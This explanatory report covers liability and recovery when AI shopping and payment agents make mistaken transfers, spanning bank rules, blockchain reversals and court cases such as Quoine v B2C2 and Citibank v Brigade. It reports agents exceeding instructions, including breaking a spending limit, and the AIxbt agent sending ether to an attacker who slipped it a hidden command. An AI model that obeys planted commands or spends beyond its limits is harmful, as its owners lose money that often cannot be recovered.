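Banks have a good argument that they cannot enforce instructions they never saw. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If banks had to refund every payment a customer later called a mistake, customers could disown any agent purchase they regretted.

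Banks can still question unusual or repeated payments. Most either let outside software read account information without moving money, or are working towards that. They also have commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. An agent that moves savings to whichever account pays the most interest would make deposits more expensive for banks. Banks are also building their own assistants, and Citi's new terms exclude its own agents.

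Merchants bear the loss when a chargeback succeeds, sometimes after sending exactly what the agent ordered. If the customer keeps the $350 printer and wins the dispute, the shop loses the printer and the money. A shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Goodwin notes that large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, while small ones have less bargaining power. Some large companies are restricting agents instead. Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's agent Muse, and United Airlines plans to limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily.

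Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for transactions that go wrong. He has an obvious interest in banks not paying, but the argument is strong because developers decide how their agents interpret instructions and when the agents ask for confirmation. Developers also see the same error across many customers, so they can correct the cause and spread the cost.

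The case is clearest when the agent broke a definite instruction, such as the $400 limit, and weaker when the instruction left the choice open. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the traveller set, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, and the provider could answer that the traveller never mentioned a minimum connection time.

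It seems fairest to hold the provider responsible when the agent disobeys an instruction and the customer responsible when the instruction was vague, but current law does not guarantee this. The customer would have to bring a claim against the provider, probably for breach of contract, and the provider's terms may limit what it owes.

### Regulators and the missing record

US regulators have so far done little to decide who pays. The Federal Trade Commission's March 2026 policy statement on AI calls for disclosure and audit trails but does not address how consumers can recover money from mistaken purchases, according to State of AI. In April, bank regulators updated their guidance on the risks of automated models and left agents out because the technology was "novel and rapidly evolving", according to Backbase's *AI in banking*.

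In June, Congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for payments by AI agents to go wrong, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

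Whoever decides these disputes will need to know what the customer asked for. TinyFish argues that the evidence should also include how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose one option over another. Goodwin recommends recording the type of purchase, the spending limit, the permitted merchants, the timing and how much discretion the agent has. The record must show what the customer reviewed and approved, and when, so a ticked box or a voice prompt is not enough.

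Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, includes such a record in the payment. The customer digitally signs a "mandate" that describes what the agent may buy and within what limits. Because the mandate is signed, neither the customer nor the provider can change it undetected after a bad purchase.

A record that the shop can read might also change the legal position. If the shop had received a signed mandate for one printer at up to $400, it could hardly claim it thought the agent could spend $900. That would weaken the argument for apparent authority under Regulation Z. The mandate would help less with a debit card, because Regulation E's exclusion depends on whether the customer gave the agent access.

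The same record can count against the customer. A mandate to buy "a good printer" with no price limit would be evidence that the agent had permission to spend the $900.

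## Reversing a blockchain transfer

Blockchain transfers have no equivalent of a chargeback. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, the sender has no right or technical means to recall it. The coins move again only if someone signs with the key to their new address, and normally only the recipient has that key.

Even so, people have undone or blocked blockchain transfers many times. Communities have changed the ledger, network operators and token issuers have frozen addresses, and exchanges have corrected their own books. Most of these cases involved huge thefts or faults in the system itself. Someone whose agent sends $5,000 to the wrong address will rarely get the same help.

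### How long a transfer takes to become final

The sender's only realistic chance to cancel a transfer is before the network records it. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a transfer often waits for a while. During that wait, the sender can sign a second transfer that sends the same coins back to their own address and pays a higher fee. The network can record only one of the two, and miners, the computers that build blocks, usually pick the one that pays more. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, allows a similar replacement, but it adds a block every 12 seconds, so few owners will notice a mistake in time unless the transfer is delayed because its fee was too low. Owners also need the agent's key to sign the replacement, so they should keep a copy.

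Once a Bitcoin transfer is in the ledger, reversing it means rewriting the ledger. Miners compete to add blocks by doing large amounts of computation, and the network follows the version of the ledger with the most computation behind it. Someone who wants to remove a transfer has to build an alternative series of blocks without it, with more computation behind it than the version everyone else is extending.

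If this attacker controls a fraction *q* of the computing power, with *q* below one half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*. For an attacker with a tenth of the power, each extra block cuts the chance to a ninth of what it was. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, published a fuller calculation in 2008 that also allows for blocks the attacker may have built in secret since the payment. It gives these chances of success:

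| Blocks | Average time | Attacker with 10% of the power | Attacker with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 20% | 63% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 1.3% | 32% |
| 6 | 1 hour | 0.02% | 13% |
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.0001% | 4% |

The chance never reaches zero, so Bitcoin has no exact moment of finality. Waiting for six blocks is only a convention.

An Ethereum transfer becomes final at a definite point. Ethereum's validators, who take the place of miners, lock up ether, the network's currency, as a deposit. Every 6.4 minutes (32 slots of 12 seconds), they vote on a checkpoint. If validators with two-thirds of the deposited ether vote for it, the checkpoint normally becomes final once the next one gets the same support. A transfer is therefore usually final 13 to 19 minutes after the network records it.

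To reverse a finalized transfer, validators would have to finalize a conflicting checkpoint, which also takes votes backed by two-thirds of the deposits. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the deposits share at least one-third, and every validator in the overlap has voted for both versions. The software can prove this and destroys their deposits. If validators had deposited 30 million ether worth $1,600 each, the reversal would cost them at least $16 billion.

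These safeguards protect a transfer against a minority trying to rewrite the ledger while everyone else follows the rules, but they do not prevent participants from agreeing to change the rules.

### When a community changes the ledger

Bitcoin's users reversed a transaction in August 2010, when the currency was 19 months old and a coin cost a few cents. A software flaw had let someone create about 184 billion bitcoin in a single transaction, although the supply is capped at 21 million. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, published a corrected version within hours, and miners who installed it resumed from the block before the one containing the false coins. By the next day their chain had overtaken the faulty one, and the network dropped about 50 blocks. Hardly anyone objected, since the currency would have been worthless otherwise.

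Ethereum's decision in 2016 was much harder. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds and pays out money automatically. It had raised about $150 million in ether. Its code paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance, so on 17 June an attacker's program withdrew the same balance repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

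Under the fund's own rules, the stolen ether then had to stay in a successor fund for several weeks, which gave the community time to argue. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a contract from which investors could claim refunds. The move did not require the attacker's signature. It left every other transaction since June in place, although people often call it a rollback.

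Opponents argued that investors had accepted the code as the fund's binding terms, faults included. They warned that if the community rescued one failed project, others would ask for the same, and governments might demand changes too. They also doubted that the change had a mandate, because the holders who voted in an informal poll had only about 5 percent of all ether, although 87 percent of that ether was counted in favor.

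Some of them kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. Anyone who had held ether before the split now had coins on both networks. Transactions on Ethereum Classic could still be reversed, even though its users had refused to change the ledger. The network had far less computing power than Ethereum, and in January 2019 the exchange Coinbase found that attackers had rewritten blocks and spent about $1.1 million worth of coins twice.

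The DAO rescue has not become a general remedy. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared piece of code that supported hundreds of Ethereum wallets from the company Parity. This locked up about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. The ether had not been stolen and could not be moved, but a proposal to restore the code still failed. In an informal vote, 55 percent opposed it, partly for fear of another split, and the developers never adopted it.

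In February 2025, after thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, some people called for Ethereum to reverse the theft. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, replied that it was not feasible. The DAO's ether had stayed in place for a month, whereas the Bybit thieves could move theirs at once, and a reversal would also have affected people who had since traded with them.

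### Validators who freeze or roll back

Newer networks often have fewer validators, who know each other and can act within hours. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on the Sui blockchain. Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the attacker was too slow to convert all of it and that validators froze $162 million.

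They did so with a file on each validator's computer that lists addresses to ignore, according to an explanation from Sui that Chainflow, a validator company, quotes. Each validator decides whether to add an address. Sui processes a transfer only if validators with more than two-thirds of the stake approve it. The stake consists of coins that validators and other holders have locked up. Validators with a third of the stake can therefore freeze an address by ignoring it.

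The freeze left the coins at the attacker's two addresses, so Cetus's customers had still recovered nothing. Validators then voted on an upgrade to move the coins. According to the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, the upgrade let another address act as the attacker's only for two transactions specified in advance. The coins went to a wallet that required four of six keys, with two each held by Cetus, the foundation and the auditing firm OtterSec.

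Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes, and the foundation left its own stake out of the count. The remaining $61 million had been moved out of reach, so Cetus planned to cover it with money from its treasury and a loan from the foundation.

The upgrade granted about as narrow a power as possible, and the vote on it was public. But validators had already frozen the thief's address without a vote, and they can do the same to anyone else they agree on, or to someone a government names.

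Berachain's validators stopped their whole network in November 2025 after a flaw in code that Berachain's exchange had copied from Balancer, another exchange program, put about $12 million of users' money at risk. The shutdown gave developers time to prepare an emergency upgrade, but recovering the money depended on the cooperation of the person whose trading program had taken it. That person said they had meant to protect the money, and returned it.

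### Why Flow dropped its rollback

Flow, another blockchain, first planned to erase several hours of its history. According to the network's own account, Flow (2026), an attacker found a way to copy tokens late on 26 December 2025, Pacific time. The copies included almost 88 billion of the network's own FLOW tokens. The first warning came about two hours after the attack began, but the unusual transfers looked like a big investor selling. Validators stopped the network almost four hours later.

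By then, about $3.9 million had left Flow through bridges, services that move value between blockchains, typically by locking tokens on one and releasing the equivalent on another. The planned rollback would have restored Flow to its state before the attack, erasing about six hours of everyone's transactions.

Bridge operators objected to a rollback. Suppose an honest customer moved $10,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those hours. The bridge locked the $10,000 on Flow and paid out the same amount on Ethereum. A rollback would have returned the customer's money on Flow without undoing the payout on Ethereum, so the bridge would have lost $10,000. A customer who had moved $10,000 the other way would have lost it, because the rollback would have erased their tokens on Flow and left their original money locked on Ethereum.

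The attacker's $3.9 million was already on other blockchains, which Flow's validators do not control. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, concluded that the rollback "would punish everyone except the attacker". Exchanges had a similar problem because their customers had deposited and traded tokens during the same hours. Flow dropped the plan within two days.

Flow instead removed only the counterfeit tokens. Validators restricted 1,060 accounts and temporarily authorized a council to remove counterfeit tokens from them. Most of these accounts did not belong to the attacker. Their owners had mostly swapped real tokens for counterfeit ones unknowingly on an exchange, and many regained access within a day. Three outside exchanges returned 484 million counterfeit FLOW. At the end of January, Flow (2026) announced that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens.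 The $3.9 million that had crossed the bridges could not be recovered this way.

A rollback does more harm when more outside systems depend on the blockchain. In 2010 Bitcoin could drop 50 blocks because little outside Bitcoin depended on them. A similar rollback now would leave exchanges and bridges with claims that no longer matched the blockchain's records.

### One coin on two networks

Whether anyone can intervene depends on the network as well as the coin. Nobody can freeze ether on Ethereum itself. Arbitrum, a separate network that processes transactions more cheaply and records the results on Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. The council used those powers after the theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026.

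About four hours after the theft began, the council moved 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's ARB tokens out of addresses linked to the thieves, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). The council changed a contract on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum, moved the assets to an address where nobody could spend them, and then restored the contract.

Releasing the assets takes much longer, because it requires a vote of ARB holders. Binance estimated that the whole process would last 49 days. Binance also promised unlimited cover for any liability of the council's members and the network's developers, much like the promise banks want before they return a mistaken wire. In December the vote passed the minimum turnout of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits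 quorum* (2026).

### Tokens whose issuer can freeze them

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Both companies can freeze an address, which stops it from sending their tokens. They don't need the validators' help because each company wrote this power into its token's smart contract.

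Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens quickly, as they did after the Binance theft. Thieves took about $6.36 billion, most of it within 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* reports that issuers, exchanges and others froze about $2.7 billion in total in the first days. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether.

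The thieves had deliberately swapped into those coins, even at a worse price. *Binance’s $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) calculates that they lost 12 percent in one case by swapping $325 million in USDT for about $285 million in ether. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI then asked exchanges and other companies to block transfers from the thieves' addresses. Such a block works only at companies that comply.

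A freeze leaves the tokens at the recipient's address, so getting the money back to the victim takes a second step. Tether's contract on Ethereum has one function that destroys the tokens at a frozen address and another that issues new ones. Suppose an agent sends 50,000 USDT to a stranger by mistake. Tether could freeze the stranger's address, destroy the 50,000 tokens and issue 50,000 new ones to the agent's owner. The total supply would not change, and the mistaken transfer would stay on the ledger.

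In September 2020, Tether recovered about $1 million of USDT that a trader had mistakenly sent to a smart contract that could not return it. The decision was easy because no one else had a claim to the money. If a stranger had received the tokens, Tether would have had to judge a dispute based on only one side's account. An issuer in that position will often want a police request or a court order, and usually has no duty to help an owner who simply made an error.

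The freeze also has to come before the recipient trades the tokens. If the stranger exchanges the 50,000 USDT for ether, the USDT belongs to whoever sold the ether, and freezing it would move the loss to someone who paid full price and did nothing wrong.

If a company's agent sends USDT or USDC by mistake, there is a small chance that the issuer will help by freezing the tokens. This help isn't available with bitcoin, which has no issuer. The issuer can also freeze the company's own tokens, for instance if the agent accepts payment from an address that the issuer later connects with a crime.

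### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

The largest mistaken credit of bitcoin on record was never recorded on the Bitcoin blockchain. On the evening of 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb was paying out cash prizes totalling about 620,000 won ($420). A staff member entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won, and the exchange credited 249 customers with 620,000 bitcoin, almost 3 percent of all the bitcoin that can ever exist. The average credit was 2,490 bitcoin, or about $166 million, according to Report's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* (2026).

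Bithumb had far fewer coins than that. The credits existed only as numbers in its own accounts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Most large exchanges work this way. When customers trade with each other, the exchange updates its own records, and it uses the blockchain only when someone deposits or withdraws coins.

Bithumb could therefore correct most of the error by changing the numbers back, and no coins left the exchange. It noticed the problem within 20 minutes, blocked trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts within 35 minutes, and recovered 618,212 bitcoin, or 99.7 percent, the same day, according to Traders Union's *Bithumb announces compensation after erroneous 620,000 BTC payout*. The article gives the number of customers as 695, perhaps because it counts everyone who won a prize and not only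 those who had claimed it.

The other 1,788 bitcoin were harder to recover because customers had already sold them to other customers, which also pushed down the price on Bithumb. Most recipients returned what they had received, but some said they had no obligation to. In April the exchange asked a court to freeze 7 bitcoin it was still missing, according to The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin in 'fat finger'* (2026). *Bithumb Wins Court Rulings Over 620,000 BTC Accounting Error* (Le, 2026) reports that in August a Seoul court ordered one customer who had sold the coins to return about 194 million won (some $130,000).

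If the customers had withdrawn real bitcoin, Bithumb would have had to rely on their goodwill and the courts to recover any of it. An owner whose agent has sent coins to the wrong place should first find out whether the address belongs to an exchange, and whether the sending and receiving accounts are both there. If they are, the transfer may be a book entry that the exchange can reverse. The exchange may still refuse, as Kraken did with its cheap bitcoin trades in November 2026.

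### What the recoveries had in common

| Case | At stake | Recovered or frozen | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | 184 billion false bitcoin | All | Miners and users |
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether | All, on the main network | Most of the Ethereum network |
| Cetus, 2025 | $223 million | $162 million | Sui's validators |
| Flow, 2025 | 88 billion false FLOW, plus other tokens | All but a small part; $3.9 million escaped | Validators, a council and exchanges |
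| Binance, 2026 | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion in the first days | Issuers, exchanges and Arbitrum's council |
| Bithumb, 2026 | 620,000 bitcoin | 618,212 the same day | The exchange |

In each case, somebody already had the power to act or could obtain it in time, and the sum was large enough to justify the effort and the damage to the system's reputation. The only money recovered was what the thieves had not yet moved out of reach. Cetus lost the $61 million that the thief exchanged in time, and the Binance thieves kept what they had converted into bitcoin and ether.

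The Parity case also met all three conditions, but the owners recovered nothing. Unlike the DAO theft, it was an accident that mainly hurt one company's customers. The network had also grown, and many people remembered the split of 2016. So these conditions seem necessary for a reversal without the recipient's consent, but they don't guarantee one. The prospects are poor for reversing a faulty agent's errors, because they will look more like Parity's accident than a theft and will nearly always be smaller.

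A recipient can still agree to return the money when there is no other way to reverse a transfer. In September 2026 hackers took almost all the bitcoin held for users of Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. The coins passed through a service called SideSwap, which forwarded them, apparently without noticing the amount, according to Narula (2026). The hackers then said, in messages written into the Bitcoin ledger, that they intended to return "most" of the money. The owner of an agent can write to a recipient in the same way, even without knowing who the recipient is, and offering a reward may help.

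### AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that agents with cryptocurrency can cause harm that is unusually hard to undo. An agent needs no bank to hold or send coins, so no institution can stop a payment or freeze the account. Nobody can erase a recorded transfer, and the receiving address shows no name, so the agent's owner may not know whom to ask or sue. They contrast these transfers with ordinary payments, which banks can often reverse after a mistake.

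Unlike a mistaken payment, which costs the agent's owner a fixed sum, a faulty smart contract can keep causing losses. If an agent publishes one, generally neither the agent nor its owner can delete it, and other people may keep sending money to it long after the owner has shut the agent down.

Marino and Juels describe an autonomous agent called Lobstar Wilde, built with the OpenClaw software, that tried to tip someone $100 in the cryptocurrency SOL but mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000. They also describe an agent called AIxbt, which sent about $100,000 of ether to an attacker who had secretly given it a command. An owner might persuade the police to investigate the second transfer, but the person who received the mistaken tip had not committed a crime by receiving it.

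Marino and Juels accept that blockchains are less rigid than their argument suggests. They mention that Ethereum has changed its ledger before, that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and that some contracts contain an "escape hatch", a function through which someone can stop or change them. They argue that agents, through their new scale and tendency to err, worsen a problem that thieves and careless people had long caused.

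The claim that no entity has the power to undo a faulty transfer is too strong as a general rule, since Sui's validators and Tether had that power. But it is close to right for the errors an agent is likely to make, because neither Ethereum's users nor Sui's validators will hold a vote to reverse a $450,000 tip. Mistaken bank payments can also be hard to recover, but the owner can at least ask the bank holding the money for help.

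Since recovery is so unlikely, the useful controls work before the transfer. Marino and Juels suggest spending limits, wallets that require a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent, and human approval for unusual payments. Contracts can also delay a transfer so that someone can cancel it. The simplest control is to keep little in the wallet. An agent that hands out $100 tips does not need $450,000. If its owner had given it $1,000 and topped it up each week, the same mistake could have cost $1,000 at most.

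## Asking a court to undo a mistaken trade or payment

If an exchange lets a mistaken trade stand, or a recipient refuses to return a payment, the remaining option is to sue. A court normally leaves the original transfer in place, but it can order whoever received the money to pay it back.

The owner of a faulty agent can ask the court to set aside a contract because of a mistake, or to order the return of money paid by mistake and not owed. If an agent pays the same $10,000 invoice twice, the owner can claim the second payment back because the contract covers only the first. If the agent agrees to pay $10,000 for goods worth $1,000, the seller has a contract for the full price, and the owner has to get that contract set aside first, which is much harder.

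### Ether at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a crypto exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing orders on it, so that customers had someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

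Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. On 19 April Quoine's system calculated from a nearly empty order book that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price when there were too few orders to calculate one. The program offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04.

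According to the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin in 13 trades for 309 ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. B2C2 won in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019), and the appeal judges agreed by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not drawn customers' attention to it clearly enough. The London Metal Exchange, by contrast, won its nickel case largely because its rules allowed it to cancel trades.

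### What kind of mistake counts

Quoine also argued that the trades had never been valid contracts, because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew about the mistake. For example, a shop that lists a $3,500 machine at $35 can probably escape a sale to a buyer who noticed the missing zeros. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

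The majority found no mistake about a term of the contract. Both sides' orders came from programs that worked as designed. The buyers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would not fail, but the majority held that a mistaken assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void.

The judges relied on an English case from 1871 about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats thinking they were old. The seller could hold him to the purchase even if the seller knew of that error, unless the seller also knew that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats. Under this rule, the owner of an AI agent that buys 500 chairs because it misread a staffing forecast would have difficulty undoing the purchase, because the agent was mistaken about the reason for the purchase, not its terms.

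### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Quoine would also have had to show that B2C2 knew of the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades until the next morning. The majority looked instead at what the programmer had known, because B2C2's program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so its offers followed from choices a person had already made.

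That person was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They accepted that he had not. He had added the price mainly to keep the program running when it lacked market data, and lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he did not know that Quoine's program had failed.

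What the programmer learns between writing the program and the trade also counts. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that a fault was emptying the order book, and had left his program running to profit from it, Quoine would have had a much stronger case. What he learned on 20 April didn't count because the trades had already been made.

Lord Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to look for knowledge of a mistake in someone who wrote the program long before the mistake happened. He asked instead what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered that question the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the trades to be set aside, as long as this did not harm third parties.

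The majority answered this well by pointing out that both sides had chosen to trade by machine without reserving a right to review the results. Mance's exception for third parties would also be hard to apply in a busy market. B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these resales should block the reversal, but in another case they could be the main dispute.

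The result seems fair, because Quoine had caused the failure and written the term that made trades irreversible. As a general rule for mistakes, though, Mance's test has the advantage of being based on the trade that actually happened.

### A program that learns after deployment

The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

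Suppose a seller's program starts with no fallback price but learns, weeks after launch, that it earns most by asking 10 bitcoin for an ether whenever the order book is nearly empty, and nobody at the firm notices. A court applying the majority's test would probably find that the programmer had no relevant knowledge. The buyer would need to show that someone at the firm found out later and let the program continue, or deliberately avoided finding out. A firm that carefully reviewed its program's behavior would therefore run more legal risk than one that failed to do so through carelessness.

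A court could close part of that gap by holding that a programmer who rewards a program only for profit should expect it to exploit other people's errors. But in Singapore, the buyer would still have to prove unconscionable conduct.

Mance's test works better because it does not depend on how the program came to make the offer. Any trader would recognise a price 250 times the market rate as an error. The test would help less with a price 30 percent above the market rate, which could reflect urgent demand or sudden news rather than an error.

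Suppose the learning program belongs to the buyer, who told it to pay no more than 0.05 bitcoin, and it pays 10. The majority thought traders had accepted whatever their programs did, at least within the programs' set limits. The buyer could argue that this purchase fell outside those limits. But the seller would still have to know of the mistake for a court to undo the purchase, and the seller can't see a limit that appears only in the program's private instructions.

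### Proposals for AI agents

Lawyers disagree about whether contracts made by such agents need new rules. *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, regards the agent as an instrument, so its user has to honour whatever terms it accepts. Zhai's *Autonomous systems* also concludes that existing contract law can deal with unexpected outputs. But Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* questions whether a person who gave vague instructions can have intended the terms that an agent chose by its own judgement.

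Cripps's view is simpler for shops and other counterparties, who can rely on what an agent agrees to. It also means that the agent's owner, like Quoine's customers, has to prove a mistake that the other side knew about.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The paper identified problems with liability for autonomous systems but proposed no reforms, according to Hill Dickinson's *Regulating artificial intelligence*. It raised the option of making AI systems legal persons, as companies are, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. That would help a claimant only if the system had its own money or insurance.

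UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is for countries that want to adopt the United Nations' model law on automated contracts. Linklaters' *Digital commerce redefined* finds no US federal law specifically about AI agents.

Most US states have an older statute on electronic contracts, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that it lets users reverse some transactions made through automated agents. But the provision on automated errors covers a mistake an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. It fits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a shop's ordering system much better than a company whose own agent makes the same mistake.

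### Citibank's $894 million mistake

Money paid by mistake is easier to recover when no contract entitles the recipient to it, but a creditor who receives it may still have a defence. Citibank spent more than two years contesting such a defence.

The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan and divert the principal to an internal account.

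To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the internal account in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. They filled in only the first. Three people checked the transaction, and all believed that one field was enough. The operator then saw a final warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "YES".

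Citibank sent out $894 million of its own money along with the interest, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. An employee found the error the next morning. Staff first blamed the software, and the bank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m.

Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon appeared insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so debt with a face value of $500 million would have sold for $100 million to $150 million.

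### Two defences to repaying the money

In New York, whose law governed the loan, someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it. The recipient can resist by showing a change of position, meaning they relied on the payment in a way that would make repayment unjust. A supplier that received a duplicate $10,000 in good faith and gave $4,000 of it to charity might have this defence, at least for the $4,000. Paying rent that was due anyway would not normally count, nor would spending the money after learning of the mistake. An owner who notifies the recipient quickly therefore limits this defence.

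Revlon's lenders could not show such reliance in the day before Citibank contacted them. They instead used discharge for value, a defence that doesn't require it. Under this defence, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt from a third party may keep it if the creditor did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had accepted the defence in 1991 in Banque Worms. A customer had cancelled an instruction to repay a loan that was due, but its bank sent nearly $2 million to the lender anyway. The court let the lender keep the money.

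The Revlon lenders won at first. Judge Jesse Furman of the Southern District of New York ruled in February 2021, in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, that they had no notice of the mistake. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" to suspect such a huge error by such a sophisticated bank. Citibank's message the next day made no difference, because he considered only what the lenders knew when the money arrived.

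The appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022 for two reasons. Revlon did not have to repay the loan until 2023, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. They also had enough warning signs to make a prudent investor ask questions:

- Citibank had not given them the advance notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required.
- Revlon seemed far too short of money to repay almost $1 billion.
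- It could have bought back much of the debt at a fraction of its face value.
- Four days earlier, it had made an offer to other creditors that was designed to avoid having to repay this loan early.

None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment. Six had not noticed the payment of principal before the bank wrote to them, but the court applied an objective test that did not depend on what each recipient believed. If other courts follow this approach, a company whose software books incoming payments automatically could not argue in its defence that nobody had looked at them. The objective test is closer to Lord Mance's reasoning than to the Singapore majority's, although the two courts applied different areas of law.

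The following table applies these rules to an agent's mistaken payment of $10,000.

| What the agent paid | Likely result in New York |
|---|---|
| An invoice that the owner had already paid | The supplier has to return the money, unless it changed its position |
| The owner's own overdue invoice, which the owner had hoped to pay later | The supplier keeps it |
| Another company's overdue debt, with nothing to suggest an error | The creditor can probably keep it |
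| Another company's debt, three years early and with clear warning signs | The creditor has to return it |

If a creditor keeps a payment of someone else's debt, the payer may have a claim against the debtor, who no longer owes that money to the creditor. Such a claim might be worth little if the debtor is as financially weak as Revlon, which filed for bankruptcy in June 2022.

By December 2022 all ten managers had agreed to return the money, and the judge dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg News' *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*.

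### Freezing the money during the case

Winning in court is of little use if the recipient has already spent or hidden the money. Citibank filed its first lawsuit six days after the payment, and the court soon issued temporary orders that barred the managers from moving the disputed funds. The managers agreed to extend the orders until the trial that December. The freeze stayed in place even after the lenders won, because Citibank might appeal.

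A claimant in a US federal court who wants a longer freeze over the defendant's objection generally has to show that it is likely to win and that, without the freeze, it would suffer harm that a later award could not repair. Since the Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Grupo Mexicano*, federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to secure an ordinary claim for damages. An owner who can identify its money in a particular account has a stronger case for a freeze. State law may also allow a claimant to have property seized before judgment.

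English courts can freeze a defendant's assets up to the value of the claim. The claimant needs a good arguable case and solid evidence that the defendant may put assets out of reach. The claimant usually also has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order proves unjustified. That compensation could be large if the order stops a business from trading.

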